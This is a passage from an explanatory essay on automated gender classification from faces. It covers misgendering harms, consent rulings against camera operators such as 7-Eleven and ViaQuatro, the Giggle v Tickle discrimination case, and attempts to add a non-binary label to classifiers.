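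The classifier is the same in both versions and may make the same mistakes. Most of the harm comes from the decision to show the result. Some cases fall in between, because an advert can reveal the label without printing it. A screen does this if it shows Leila the message "Gentlemen, start your morning right", or if everybody knows that it shows razors to men and perfume to women.

Quaresmini and Zanotti argue that software cannot misgender anyone intentionally, because it has no intentions, but that its designers, developers and operators have a responsibility to prevent misgendering. In the case of the two billboards, whoever chose to put the label on the screen made a private error public, and can't attribute all the resulting harm to the error rate.

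### Non-binary people

A better classifier might label Leila correctly every time, but it could never label Robin correctly if it had only two labels. Quaresmini and Zanotti distinguish denial from erasure: misgendering a trans woman denies that she belongs to a category the system recognises, whereas misgendering a non-binary person removes their category altogether.

People often misgender non-binary people too. In the Canadian survey, 40% of non-binary participants who had received all the gender-affirming care they wanted were still misgendered daily. Few strangers will guess that someone is non-binary, whatever the person looks like. But a stranger can learn that Robin is non-binary, while a system with only two labels has no correct label for Robin, even if Robin provides that information.

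For a non-binary person, "male" and "female" are both wrong, but they may not be equally bad. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a non-binary person assigned female at birth who dresses in masculine clothes or takes testosterone so that strangers will take them for a man, because being taken for a woman is more painful. Robin, who chose M on a passport as the less inaccurate option, might likewise find "female" more painful than "male" from a classifier, but an accuracy score would count the two as equally wrong.

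Adding a third label would not fully solve the problem. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that some people reject gender categories entirely, so any label would be wrong for them. A correct label can also expose someone. If the billboard displayed "NON-BINARY" over Robin's head, the label would be correct, but it would reveal Robin's gender to everybody at the bus stop.

### Cis people whom the software misreads

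By the simpler definition, a classifier that labels Tom "female" misgenders him too. He might be annoyed or embarrassed, and he could lose a discount like anyone else. He isn't trans, so the label can't expose him as trans, but people could wrongly conclude that he is. If a screen labels a cis woman with cropped hair "male", she could face the hostility that some people direct at trans women.

One of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees expected cis people to react badly to wrong guesses, and said that the software could equally misread her wife. Another thought a cis person would find it easier to say "Oh, that's wrong" and move on, whereas for many trans people being misgendered is a daily fight. That seems likely for Tom if the software misreads him once, but less likely for people it misreads repeatedly. Darker-skinned women had by far the highest error rates in the 2018 audit of commercial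 services.

There is little evidence on whether misgendering by these systems harms cis people. Hamidi and colleagues interviewed only trans people and suggested interviewing cis people next. Beretta and colleagues' questionnaire was open to cis participants, but their findings do not separate cis people's reactions from those of others.

### Is it harm or only offence?

A sceptic could say that a wrong label on a screen is unpleasant but harmless, and that nobody has a right never to be offended. On this view, harm means a setback to something like health, money or safety.

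Exposure and practical loss are harms even by that standard. If Leila's employer learns from a badge that she is trans and fires her, she has been harmed regardless of how she felt about the badge.

The sceptic is partly right about distress. For many people, a single wrong label that nobody acts on is closer to an offence than to an injury, and some of the Canadian participants were not upset by misgendering at all. The usual reply is that the damage adds up. Kapusta relies on the concept of microaggressions, everyday slights that may be unintentional and look trivial one at a time but wear people down. The Canadian results weakly support that idea for anxiety, but no study has measured how much machines contribute. Research has therefore not shown that a single billboard's labels damage people's mental health, nor has it ruled this out.

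Kapusta also replies that misgendering can undermine self-respect, meaning the value a person sees in their choices and plans because those are their own. This reply does not depend on how anyone feels on a given day. Someone who has rebuilt her life in order to live as a woman, and whom others persistently treat as a man, may find it harder to believe that the life she chose is worth pursuing. The argument is convincing when applied to Laura's doctor, or to a government that refuses to change her documents, because they have authority over her. A snack machine has very little authority, though it might gain some if people believe, as several of the interviewees did, that a computer's classification is more objective than a person's.

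Another objection is that a true statement can't harm anyone in the relevant sense. If "man" and "woman" name sexes, as Byrne argues, then the label "male" is true of Leila, and she has no error to complain about. That would weaken the case based on distress, since people sometimes have to put up with hearing true things they dislike. It would not affect the case based on exposure, since a visitor would have good reason to object to a badge that printed their medical diagnosis, even if it was accurate.

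## Consent to being classified

Although the billboard deleted everything after a second, Robin still complained that nobody had asked permission. The billboard filmed Robin, inferred a gender from the picture, and used the result to choose an advert, and each of these steps calls for separate permission.

### Three permissions

People often agree to be recorded without agreeing to be classified, or agree to be classified without agreeing to have the result shared. When Leila walks into a shop under a sign about security cameras, she accepts that a guard may watch her on a screen, but the sign gives her no reason to expect that software will classify her gender. When Robin tries a phone app that guesses people's age and gender, Robin agrees to the picture and the guess, but not to the app's maker selling the guess to an advertiser.

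Robin cannot have disclosed being male by walking past a camera, because Robin isn't male. Robin showed the camera a face, a haircut and a jacket, and the operator's software added the label "male". A defender of the software might say that inference needs no separate permission, because Leila shows her gender to everyone she passes. That has some force in her case, since she dresses so that people will see a woman, but the software added her label in the same way as Robin's, even though hers is right.

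Treating consent to being filmed as consent to inference also raises a more general problem. Software can guess age and mood from the same picture, and future software may guess other things. Someone who agrees to be filmed can't know what all those guesses will be, so it makes little sense to say they have agreed to them all.

### What four operators told people

Stickers on the doors of the Toronto Eaton Centre told shoppers that they were being recorded on video for "safety and security" and directed them to a privacy policy. About 2,300 words into that 5,000-word policy, Cadillac Fairview mentioned cameras that might help it in "predicting demographic information" about visitors. Investigators for the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial partners asked for a copy of the policy at the mall's service desk, but the employee seemed confused and had none. When the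 investigators returned and asked again, the employee printed a "privacy statement" instead of the full policy.

Cadillac Fairview argued that it didn't need consent, because anonymous estimates of age and gender are not personal information, and that if it did, the policy was enough. The commissioners rejected both arguments. They said nobody looking up a shop on a map would expect the map to photograph them and convert their face into numbers, so the company should have asked for express, opt-in consent on the spot. They suggested a message on the screen, and said the map should work equally well for people who declined. The company disagreed with the findings. It had already switched the software off and promised to obtain "adequate consent" if it ever resumed, but it refused to promise that the consent would be opt-in.

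The convenience-store chain 7-Eleven had a better claim to consent, because its customers chose to use the device. From June 2020 to August 2021, tablets in 700 Australian stores invited customers to complete a survey about their visit. The tablet photographed each customer at the start and end of the survey. Software estimated the customer's age and gender and made a faceprint, a numerical representation of the face, which it compared with others from the same tablet over the previous 20 hours. 7-Eleven mainly wanted to catch people who answered more than once, such as an employee posing as a customer to praise their own work, but it also wanted a rough demographic profile of its customers. By March 2021 it had about 1.6 million completed surveys.

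7-Eleven provided no information on or near the tablets about the photographs. The company used three different notices at its store entrances, all with a picture of a camera. Only one mentioned consent. It said that anyone entering agreed to "facial recognition cameras capturing and storing your image". 7-Eleven argued that the system was optional because customers who objected could ignore the tablet or stay out of the store.

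In *Commissioner initiated investigation into 7-Eleven Stores Pty Ltd (Privacy)* (2021), Angelene Falk, then Australia's information commissioner, accepted that customers used 7-Eleven's survey tablet voluntarily, but not that using it showed agreement to a photograph and a faceprint. Consent has to be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and the person has to be capable of giving it. Customers could easily have taken the door notices for ordinary warnings about security cameras, and the online privacy policy bundled many uses of data together. Falk also found that 7-Eleven did not need the biometric data, partly because it could have added questions about age range and gender to the survey.

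Falk ordered 7-Eleven to destroy the faceprints. The company later reactivated facial recognition by mistake. The Australian regulator, the OAIC, investigated again and closed the case once it was satisfied that the company had taken steps to prevent a repeat.

The Australian findings concern the photographs and faceprints, not the gender labels. But Falk relied on two definitions that support treating an inferred gender as new information. An organisation can collect information by creating it from information it already holds, and personal information includes opinions about an identifiable person, true or not. If a record could be traced to Robin, the entry "male" would count as personal information about Robin even though it is false.

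Passengers on São Paulo's metro Line 4 could be classified just by standing on a platform. The line's private operator, ViaQuatro, installed advertising screens with cameras on platform doors at seven stations. The head of the supplier, AdMobilize, told METRO Magazine that the system measured people's gender, age, how long they stood there, and expressions such as happiness and dissatisfaction. ViaQuatro did not tell passengers about this. When a consumer organisation sued in 2018, ViaQuatro replied that the doors detected faces without recognising anyone, stored no images and produced only statistics. Early in the case, a court made it switch off the cameras and cover them with stickers.

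Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição (2021) ruled against ViaQuatro. The company had to prove that it stored nothing and identified no one, but it had never requested an expert examination of the equipment in the stations. It had also admitted to working out passengers' gender, age group and emotions. The judge wrote that even detecting a face without identifying anyone "seems" to involve biometric data, for which Brazilian law requires specific consent. She considered filming passengers for their safety acceptable and even necessary, but objected to filming them for market research without their consent.

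The court awarded R$100,000 in collective damages, a thousandth of what the plaintiff, Idec, had asked for. Idec (2023) reported that an appeal court raised the sum to R$500,000 in 2023 and that ViaQuatro could still appeal. In an expert opinion filed in the case, the digital-rights group Access Now warned that gender recognition systematically harms trans and non-binary people (*Data for sale in Brazil*, 2020). Conceição did not take up that argument and relied on privacy, consumer rights and the protection of children.

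The University of Waterloo could not have asked its students for permission, because it didn't know that its snack machines analysed faces. It found out in February 2024, when one of them displayed an error message with the words "FacialRecognition.App". Students complained, and the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario ruled against the university in 2025. The university had argued that the sensors were too coarse to produce an identifiable picture and that images lasted only milliseconds. The investigator pointed to a sample image of photographic quality in the machines' documentation, and found that holding an image of a face in memory for even a moment counts as collecting it.

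Students' consent could not have made the Waterloo vending machines lawful. Ontario's law for public institutions allows them to collect personal information only if the collection is authorised by statute, used for law enforcement, or necessary for a lawful activity. The machines did not need to analyse faces to sell snacks. The university removed the machines and accepted the investigator's recommendations.

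The table sorts what each operator told people by the permission it concerned.

| Operator | Filming | Inferring gender | Using the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillac Fairview | Door stickers about security | "Demographic information", deep in a policy | General business purposes, in the same policy |
| 7-Eleven | Door notices, one with consent wording | Nothing | A different purpose, "identity verification", in a policy |
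| ViaQuatro | Nothing about these cameras | Nothing | Nothing |
| University of Waterloo | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

No operator asked specifically for permission to infer gender. The rulings only partly address this, because most of them depend on the picture or the faceprint rather than the inference of gender. The Canadian commissioners even accepted that estimates of age and gender would not be personal information on their own. European Union law calls the act of classification "biometric categorisation".

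### Videos that people had published themselves

Some faces used in research come from pictures that people chose to make public. The HRT Transgender Dataset, named after hormone replacement therapy, consists of material from YouTube videos in which trans people documented their transitions. A public university in the United States collected it for work on facial recognition. Pictures of one person over months of hormone treatment can show whether software still recognises a face as it changes.

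Posting a transition video lets strangers watch it, but it isn't consent for a laboratory to copy the video, measure the person's face and pass the results on to other researchers. The dataset's name also labels everyone in it as trans. Someone who later doesn't want strangers to know they are trans can delete the video from YouTube, but that does not remove the copies.

In *Autobiography of an Audit*, Keyes, Austin and Zimmer (2020) described their attempts to find out how the university had built the dataset and what followed from it. They argue that outsiders have little chance to scrutinise such research, because ethics boards have limited oversight of research using online content and researchers are guarded about how they collect and share data. In *Feeling fixes*, a later account of the audit, Keyes and Austin report finding "paradigmatic examples of algorithmic injustices" and treat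 their own emotional reactions as part of the study. Keyes was already a prominent critic of AGR, so that phrase is best read as a critic's judgement, though the argument about consent does not depend on it.

If publishing a picture doesn't give permission to analyse it, the 2019 audit is a problem for critics, because it ran gender classifiers on trans and non-binary people's public Instagram photographs without their consent. The audit has a good defence, since it exposed errors that affect those same people and the researchers left out a service that might have reused the pictures. But anyone who accepts this as a reason for going ahead without consent should be willing to hear similar reasons from other researchers, and to ask how much their work would help the people in the pictures.

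### The defence that nobody is identified

The operators of the four camera systems all argued that the software did not identify anyone, and most added that it deleted the pictures almost immediately. Sixteen:Nine's *Canada’s Privacy Commissioner Takes Shopping Mall Operator To Task Over Video Analytics*, an article for the digital-signage trade, defends the malls on the same grounds, calling facial recognition "WILDLY different" from software that estimates age and gender and discards the video.

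The distinction is real, but two of the four operators kept much more than this defence suggests. The server with five million numerical representations belonged to Mappedin, Cadillac Fairview's contractor. Mappedin could not explain why it had kept them, because the programmer responsible had left. It also held sixteen hours of test video from two malls, some of it with sound. 7-Eleven's supplier kept photographs for seven days and had no set date for deleting faceprints. ViaQuatro never proved its claim. The claim appears to have been true at Waterloo, where the investigator found no sign that anyone had kept the faces.

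The defence is sometimes accurate, but a person looking at a camera can't tell when it is, and the operator may not know either. Cadillac Fairview had denied that its directories had any recognition capability, but the expert report it commissioned to support its case named FaceNet.

A record can also single somebody out without naming them. 7-Eleven's system had to tell customers apart to catch repeat answers, and Falk considered that enough to make them identifiable. The Canadian commissioners thought an age and gender estimate could be traced to a person when the record also contained a faceprint, a place and a time. The Waterloo machines stored the time of each sale with the estimated age and gender, and separately stored the time of each card payment. The university said nobody could match the two.

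The defence has had some success in court. In 2025, the British Columbia Supreme Court refused to let shoppers sue Cadillac Fairview as a group, a ruling summarised by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The judge accepted the company's expert evidence that nobody could identify a person from the stored numbers or use them to recover a face. But the judge was deciding only whether the case could go ahead as a class action, and could not treat the commissioners' findings as proof of what had happened.

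The judge also found no factual basis for concluding that people could say whether they had looked at a directory in one of the malls during the relevant period. If a system keeps no names and people don't notice it classifying them, anyone who objects will struggle to prove that they were classified.

If the defence is entirely true, it answers the most serious worries, which are tracking, leaks and exposure. It doesn't answer Robin's complaint that nobody asked, because the billboard can choose an advert for Robin without knowing Robin's name.

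How much that complaint matters depends on how the classification is used. A mall could pay someone to stand at the entrance and count men and women with a clicker. That person would miscount Robin, but few people would call this a serious wrong. Software that kept only the same totals would be a little worse, mainly because it films people and they can't see it counting. Anonymity and quick deletion therefore make classifying people without their permission a much smaller wrong, even though they still haven't agreed to it.

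### Whether asking would be enough

The remedy in most of these rulings is to ask for consent properly, but this is difficult. The Canadian commissioners suggested that the map could display its message as soon as the software detected a face, but by then the camera would already have filmed the person being asked. Switching on the camera only after someone touched the map would avoid this, but it could still film people standing behind the user without their consent.

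Asking for consent works best on a device with one user at a time. Falk expected 7-Eleven to put a notice on or beside the tablet, where customers would read it before the first photograph. On a crowded metro platform, a sign could inform many of the passengers, but walking past it does not amount to consent. Some passengers will not have seen it, and some are children. Those who do see it can at least avoid the camera if they have somewhere else to stand.

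A person also has to be able to refuse without losing much. 7-Eleven suggested that customers could stay out of the store, which is little help to a driver who needs petrol. Refusing is harder on the metro, where a commuter who objects to the doors may have no other practical way to get to work. In an opinion that Conceição endorsed, prosecutors called the "mandatory character" of ViaQuatro's survey its gravest abuse. The Canadian commissioners set the condition that the map should work for people who decline, and the same condition should apply to any service of this kind.

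Even then, refusing could reveal what a person wanted to keep private. If Leila has to ask a guard for an entrance without a camera, and most people who ask are trans, the guard may infer that she is trans. An operator can reduce this risk by leaving the camera off unless someone turns it on, so that people who object don't have to do anything.

Opt-in consent would make some of these systems much less useful. A mall that wants to know who walks past would learn only about the people who agreed, and they may differ from those who did not. An operator can therefore have an honest commercial reason to dislike opt-in, but worse statistics do not justify counting silence as agreement.

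Consent is most complicated when the label is wrong. Suppose a map asks for permission to estimate age and gender, and Leila taps "yes". In bad light, it labels her "male". She agreed to an estimate, and estimates can be wrong, so she can't say nobody asked her. She could still say the question was misleading if the operator knew its software made far more mistakes with trans people and did not mention it.

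Robin, who is non-binary, faces no such gamble, because a system with two labels is certain to be wrong. An offer to "estimate your gender" omits the fact that matters most to Robin. It would be more honest to write "We will record you as male or female." Some non-binary people might agree to that anyway, perhaps for a discount, and they could not complain that they were classified without permission.

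Consenting to a guess also doesn't mean agreeing with it. Leila's "yes" allowed the map to produce a label, but "male" is not her own statement about herself, so she can still ask the mall to correct or delete it. Her consent also doesn't cover later uses of the label. If the mall wants to sell its records to an insurer a year later, it needs to ask her again.

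## When a gender classification decides who gets in

Gatekeeping systems use a gender label to control access or set its terms. An app might admit only people labelled "female", a ticket machine might charge them less, and a security checkpoint might use the label to decide whom to search. People can ignore an advert chosen for the wrong gender, but a wrong label in these systems can immediately keep them out, raise their fare or get them searched. Whoever runs the system has to decide which mistakes are worse.

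### The threshold trade-off

Suppose 1,000 women and 200 men apply to a women-only service that checks selfies. Software gives each selfie a confidence score for "female" and admits the applicant if the score is above a threshold the operator chose. The table compares two thresholds, using invented numbers.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Women rejected | 80 (8%) | 20 (2%) |
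| Men admitted | 4 (2%) | 20 (10%) |
| All mistakes | 84 | 40 |
| Men as a share of everyone admitted | 0.4% | 2% |

Some men score higher than some women, so lowering the threshold admits more of both. Here, the loose threshold admits 60 more women and 16 more men than the strict one. An operator who prefers the strict threshold is treating the admission of one man as at least as bad as the rejection of 3.75 women. Whether that is right depends on more than accuracy. The loose threshold makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but a support group for women who have left violent partners might still choose the strict one, while a shop offering a discount would have little reason to.

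The choice of threshold also depends on how many men apply. If 5,000 men tried to join instead of 200, the loose threshold would admit 500 of them, and about a third of the members would be men. The strict threshold would admit 100, and men would be about a tenth of the members. The same software with the same threshold can therefore work well when few men apply but badly when hostile users try to join in large numbers.

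Like overall accuracy, the 2% rejection rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. If 25 of the 1,000 women are trans and the loose threshold rejects five of them, the rejection rate is 20% for trans women and 1.5% for cis women.

An operator has to decide whom the service is for before it can count mistakes. Admitting Leila, a trans woman, is correct if the service is for all women, but a mistake if it is only for people recorded as female at birth. Under the second rule, rejecting a trans man is also a mistake. Changing the threshold can't turn one rule into the other, because the software's only input is an image of a face.

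### How Giggle checked its users

Giggle for Girls, an Australian social app for women, used a check of this kind until the app closed in 2022. The details come from the Federal Court of Australia's 2024 trial judgment and the appeal judgment by Perry, Abraham and Kennett (2026), *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*.

Giggle's founder, Sall Grover, had the idea for the app after therapy for sexual abuse, where she learned the value of a strong support network. She wanted a "refuge away from men" where women could talk, look for work or flatmates, and date other women, without harassment or unwanted sexual pictures. Soon after the first version appeared in February 2020, more than 5,000 people whom Grover judged to be male from their selfies tried to join. The trial judge could not tell whether that number included trans women. By September 2021, the app had about 20,000 users.

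New users gave a phone number and took a selfie. Software from the company Kairos then estimated whether the face was female or male, and admitted the person if the estimate was "female". Kairos described this as gender detection, which Grover took to mean detecting biological sex.

According to the trial judgment, the software was purportedly 94% accurate, a level Grover chose so that it would turn away fewer women with poor photographs while still stopping most men. Accuracy depends on the pictures people submit, so an operator can't normally choose it, and the 94% may have been a confidence threshold instead. The judgments don't explain what the number measured. The trial judge did accept that, at this stage, Grover had deliberately set the software to err on the side of letting women in.

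Anyone the software rejected saw a message beginning with "oops" and could try another selfie. Giggle was not notified of rejections, so its staff could see the men the software had wrongly admitted but not the women it had wrongly rejected, unless those women complained. An operator in that position will tend to think its threshold is too loose, because it mainly sees wrongful admissions.

Grover, her mother and a friend also looked through the selfies of people the software had admitted, and blocked anyone they thought was a man. Adding a stricter human check to a loose automatic one makes sense if the human has better information, but Giggle's reviewers had the same selfies as the software.

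### Roxanne Tickle's account

Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, had lived as a woman since about 2017. She had gender-affirming surgery in 2019, and in 2020 the state of Queensland reissued her birth certificate with her sex recorded as female. When she registered with Giggle in February 2021, Kairos accepted her selfie. She read other people's posts over the next few months but found few users to connect with and lost interest.

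Around September 2021, Tickle found she could no longer post or comment. The trial judge concluded that Grover had probably only just reached Tickle's selfie in a backlog, because between 50 and 5,000 people a day were trying to join. Grover did not remember the decision, but said she would have "seen the photo and just gone, Male, and blocked".

Tickle emailed to ask what had gone wrong. Grover apologised, asked for her phone number and promised to look into the problem personally. Grover then looked up the selfie, decided that it showed a man, blocked Tickle's number and stopped replying. Tickle complained to the Australian Human Rights Commission and went to court when Giggle declined conciliation.

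The software let Tickle in, but a person then judged her appearance, and the courts found that judgement unlawful. The case therefore shows what can happen when a human reviewer makes the final decision from the same photograph, but it is poor evidence that gender classifiers exclude trans women.

### Why ignorance was no defence

Australia's Sex Discrimination Act bans anyone who provides a service from discriminating on the ground of gender identity. The Act defines gender identity to include a person's gender-related appearance and mannerisms as well as their sense of self. Discrimination can be direct or indirect, but the same conduct can't be both.

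Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of their gender identity, or because of a characteristic that people with that identity generally have or that others generally attribute to them. Perry gives the example of a barber who serves only cis men and turns away a trans man. Indirect discrimination means imposing a condition that looks neutral but disadvantages a group. For example, if an employer never amends staff records, a trans woman may have to reveal that she is trans to explain an old name.

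In 2024, the trial judge found that Giggle and Grover had discriminated indirectly against Tickle. Nobody had proved that Grover knew Tickle was trans when blocking her, and the judge thought direct discrimination required that knowledge. But requiring users to look like cis women in their selfies put trans women at a disadvantage whether or not Grover knew who was trans. The judge awarded Tickle A$10,000. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Federal Court of Australia finds that a transgender woman was indirectly discriminated* (2024) describes this as the first court decision that the Act protects trans women from discrimination based on gender identity.

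Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026, the Full Court, a bench of three Federal Court judges, replaced the finding with two acts of direct discrimination: blocking Tickle and refusing to readmit her. Perry and colleagues held that Tickle did not have to prove that Grover knew she was trans, for several reasons:

- The Act does not mention knowledge, so the court would have had to read that requirement into it.
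- The Act covers treatment based on characteristics, and Grover had acted on what two of the judges called, "for want of a better expression, male facial features". People generally associate such features with trans women.
- People usually judge someone's gender by appearance, without being told. If the Act required knowledge, trans people might have to disclose that they are trans before it protected them.
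- Grover does not accept that trans women are women. If she could avoid liability by denying that Tickle's gender identity exists, the people most opposed to recognising trans women would be the hardest to hold responsible.

The second reason matters most for gender classifiers, although the judges did not discuss its effect on them. A classifier sorts Leila by her appearance, without any information that she is trans. If ignorance were a defence to direct discrimination, a company could ban trans women, use face-classification software to enforce the ban, and truthfully say that it did not know whom the software had turned away.

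The court also had to decide whose treatment to compare with Tickle's. Giggle proposed a cis man. It would have blocked him too, so on that comparison it had not treated Tickle any worse. The judges chose a cis woman, whom Giggle would have admitted. Perry reasoned that Tickle had tried to join because she identified as a woman, and that comparing her with a man would repeat the treatment she was complaining about. Abraham and Kennett, writing jointly, thought the comparison worked only if Tickle was a woman under the Act. They found that she was, relying on ordinary Australian usage and Parliament's 2013 amendments to the Act.

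The court raised the award to A$20,000, of which A$12,000 was for the discrimination itself and A$8,000 was for Grover's conduct afterwards. That conduct included repeatedly calling Tickle a man in court when Grover's defence did not require it, and portraying Tickle as a predatory man. The judges accepted that the exclusion had hurt Tickle, but described her evidence of harm as limited and noted that she had no medical evidence. The award therefore does not measure the damage done by one wrong decision about a selfie.

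Giggle needed special leave, which is permission from Australia's highest court, the High Court, to appeal again. The court's online entry *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), dated 10 September 2026, lists six judges but does not state the outcome. If the court refused special leave, the Full Court's ruling would be final.

### The case for a female-only service

Grover's reasons for wanting an app without men are serious, and nothing in the judgments suggests that she invented them. According to her evidence, thousands of unwelcome people applied, and some who got in posted threats against feminists who oppose including trans women. Fourteen users gave written evidence in support of the app. A woman who has been abused by men may want to talk in a place without anyone she regards as male, and knowing that someone is legally a woman may not comfort her.

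Grover regards sex at birth as the only valid basis for calling someone a woman, as do some philosophers. She wrote in a July 2020 blog post that she had once argued for admitting trans women who had "transitioned", against the wishes of others on her team. By about June 2020, Giggle's position was that no trans women should have access.

In court, Giggle argued that it had excluded Tickle because of her perceived sex, regardless of her gender identity. On this account, Grover had done what anyone does when they recognise a man by sight, and she described the software as the digital equivalent. The argument has some force, because nobody showed that Grover had picked Tickle out as trans. But Giggle accepted that it intended to exclude trans women, and the Act applies even if gender identity is only one of several reasons for a decision.

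Giggle also relied on a provision that allows "special measures" to achieve equality between groups, such as men and women. It argued that if the app was a special measure for women, excluding trans women from it could not be discrimination of any kind. Perry and colleagues accepted that the provision could be read this way but rejected the reading because of the results it would produce. Under that reading, for example, a women-only swimming class could exclude lesbians and still count as a measure for equality. They held that a measure aimed at equality between the sexes is a defence only against a claim of sex discrimination. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Full Federal Court finds two acts of direct discrimination* (2026) concludes from this that the Act creates no hierarchy of rights. The Commission welcomed the ruling, and its Sex Discrimination Commissioner had made submissions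 in the case as an impartial adviser to the court.

Abraham and Kennett acknowledged that the Act may limit how far people can pursue "some understandings of women's rights", and said it was not for the court to decide whether that was good. A reader can therefore accept their interpretation of the Act and still think Parliament should allow female-only services that exclude trans women.

Even then, a selfie would be a bad way to control entry to a single-sex app, for the same reason that a face classifier would be a bad way to control entry to single-sex changing rooms. Grover told the court that Giggle welcomed trans men and non-binary people recorded as female at birth, but a trans man with a beard would probably fail the photo check. She also said that many users who did not look stereotypically female had stayed on the app, which suggests that she tried to allow for such cases.

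### What the court left open

In *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), a short summary published with the judgment, the Federal Court of Australia stresses that Giggle had not argued that any of the Act's general exemptions applied. These include exemptions for services that can be provided only to members of one sex, for religious schools, and for sports in which strength, stamina or physique matters. An organisation can also apply for an exemption in advance. The Lesbian Action Group applied for one to hold events without men, trans women, or bisexual and heterosexual women. The Human Rights Commission refused in 2023 and a tribunal upheld the refusal, but in April 2026 a Federal Court judge allowed the group's challenge. The ruling against Giggle therefore does not mean that every women-only service in Australia has to admit trans women.

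The court also did not decide whether Giggle was a special measure for women, since that would not have been a defence to this claim. Reasonableness can be a defence to indirect discrimination, but the court did not consider whether the appearance check was reasonable because Giggle had not properly raised the point at trial. Abraham and Kennett left open whether ordinary usage now treats a trans woman who has not had surgery as a woman.

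The court also did not rule on what would have happened if Kairos had rejected Tickle. Under its reasoning, an operator with a policy against trans women would probably be in the same position whether a person or a program applied it. Abraham and Kennett called the appearance test a "decision-making tool" for excluding people whom Grover did not consider women, and software could also be such a tool.

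A service might instead welcome all women but use a classifier that rejects trans women more often than cis women. Nobody there intends to exclude Leila. Her claim would look more like indirect discrimination, and the operator could try to show that the check was reasonable. Under the Act, courts must consider how serious the disadvantage is, how feasible it would be to reduce it, and whether it is proportionate to what the operator wants to achieve. An operator that had never measured how many trans women its software turned away would struggle to show that the check was reasonable.

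### Whether there was another way in

Giggle's only second check was another look at the user's face. Grover said that when blocked users emailed, she would look at their selfie again and ask for a new one if she was unsure. Blocked users could not reach her through the app's contact form, and she said that staff deleted or did not read many of the emails because so many were abusive. Tickle reached her but lost her place on the app because of the same selfie.

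Giggle could have asked for identity documents, but that would not have enforced its rule, since Tickle's birth certificate says she is female. Women seeking a refuge would also have had to send their documents to an app. Giggle could instead have admitted anyone who said she was a woman and removed users who harassed others. This would have dealt with behaviour directly, but it would not have satisfied a user who objected to the presence of any man, even one who harassed nobody.

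A wrong classification does much less harm when it affects only a price. On 18 March 2019, Equal Pay Day in Germany, the Berlin transport company BVG offered women a 21% discount on tickets, to match the country's gender pay gap. Ticket machines with face-scanning software were meant to identify the women. Giving the discount to a man would have lost BVG very little, only 63 cents on a €3 ticket. A woman misclassified as male would lose the same 63 cents and might also be embarrassed in front of a queue. This difference favours a very loose threshold for granting the discount, or no classifier at all.

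Berlin also had an easy alternative, a button marked "women's ticket" that would have let buyers decide for themselves. The risk was that some men would cheat on one day of the year. A clerk could have sold the ticket to anyone the machine misread, as long as the clerk took the customer's word. A clerk who judged by appearance would have repeated Giggle's mistake of checking one guess about gender with another.

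Airport body scanners work in the opposite order, with a person guessing the passenger's gender and software acting on the guess. On the scanners that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) used for many years, an officer pressed a button for male or female based on how each passenger looked. The software flagged anything unusual for a body of that sex, and an officer then searched that part of the body by hand. If the officer pressed "female" for a trans woman who had not had genital surgery, the software could flag her groin. If the officer pressed "male", it could flag her breasts. Correctly recognising her as a woman could therefore still lead to a search, because the software used the gender setting to predict her anatomy.

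Passengers could usually choose a pat-down instead of the scanner, but their gender still mattered because TSA assigned an officer of the same gender to do it. Removing the scanner's gender setting was the better alternative. A scanner is supposed to find weapons and explosives, which doesn't require knowing who is a woman, unlike restricting an app to women or offering them a discount.

In March 2022, TSA announced that it would replace the gender-based software with a more accurate version that had no gender setting, starting later that year. That announcement is not a reliable guide to how American scanners operate in late 2026, because President Trump ordered federal agencies in January 2025 to go by sex instead of gender identity.

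## Repairing, replacing or withdrawing the technology

The TSA planned to remove the gender setting from its scanners. Most proposals for AGR are less drastic. From the smallest change to the largest, a developer can train the classifier on more varied faces, let people correct its guesses, withhold some guesses, ask people their gender instead, or stop offering the classifier.

### More varied faces and a third label

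In *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020), Wu, Protopapas and colleagues tried to repair a classifier with new training data and a "non-binary" label. They assembled two image sets from the web. One had 12,000 pictures of 168 people with a mix of skin tones, 21 of them LGBTQ. The other had 2,000 pictures of 67 public figures from Wikipedia's list of people with non-binary gender identities.

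They first trained an ordinary two-label network on Adience. Few people in Adience have dark skin, so they added altered copies of existing pictures. This raised the share of dark-skinned women from 2.5% to 16% but added no new people. The network agreed with the labels on 94.4% of Adience's test pictures. They then reused layers of this network, which already responded to useful visual patterns, and trained new final layers to choose between three labels. They built three such networks, one from a general image network called VGG16. Each network gave three probabilities per picture, and a logistic regression combined the nine probabilities into a final label. The table shows the accuracy on 1,260 pictures from the new collections.

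| | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| Women | 85.8% | 88.7% |
| Non-binary people | 0% | 92.0% |
| Everyone | 51.7% | 90.4% |

The two-label network was bound to mislabel all 510 test pictures of non-binary people, which account for most of its 609 errors. On the pictures of men and women, errors fell only from 99 to about 80, and Wu and colleagues noticed that people of colour and LGBTQ people were still more likely than others to be mislabelled.

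The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the same people may appear in both the training and test pictures. The collection has about 30 pictures of each non-binary person, and Wu and colleagues do not say that they split the pictures by person. A network trained on fifteen pictures of a singer labelled "non-binary" can label a sixteenth correctly by recognising the singer.

The sample is also unusual. The three people Wu and colleagues name as examples are all drag performers. Keyes told VentureBeat that celebrity culture polices how people look, and compared building the collection to fixing bias against women by adding pictures only of women with pigtails.

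Keyes also objected to the third label itself, because non-binary people "present in very different ways". Training a classifier on more pictures would not give it a common appearance to sort them by.

Because non-binary people are a small minority, even a fairly accurate system would usually be wrong when it applied a third label. In the earlier crowd of 10,000, 50 people were non-binary, and a system that correctly labelled 92% of them would find 46. If it also gave the label to 5% of the other 9,950 (about 498 people), only about one in twelve people labelled "non-binary" would be non-binary. The 5% is an assumption, but Wu and colleagues' system gave about 11% of men and women a wrong label of some kind.

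A third label addresses the complaint that the software has no place for non-binary people. It does not resolve the complaints about authority and consent, because the operator still decides from a picture. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection does not represent people who reject gender labels. They propose replacing labels with a scale from femininity to masculinity, using measurements such as the angle of the head. A scale might describe Robin's appearance less crudely, but it would still describe only appearance, and its midpoint would not represent a person with no gender.

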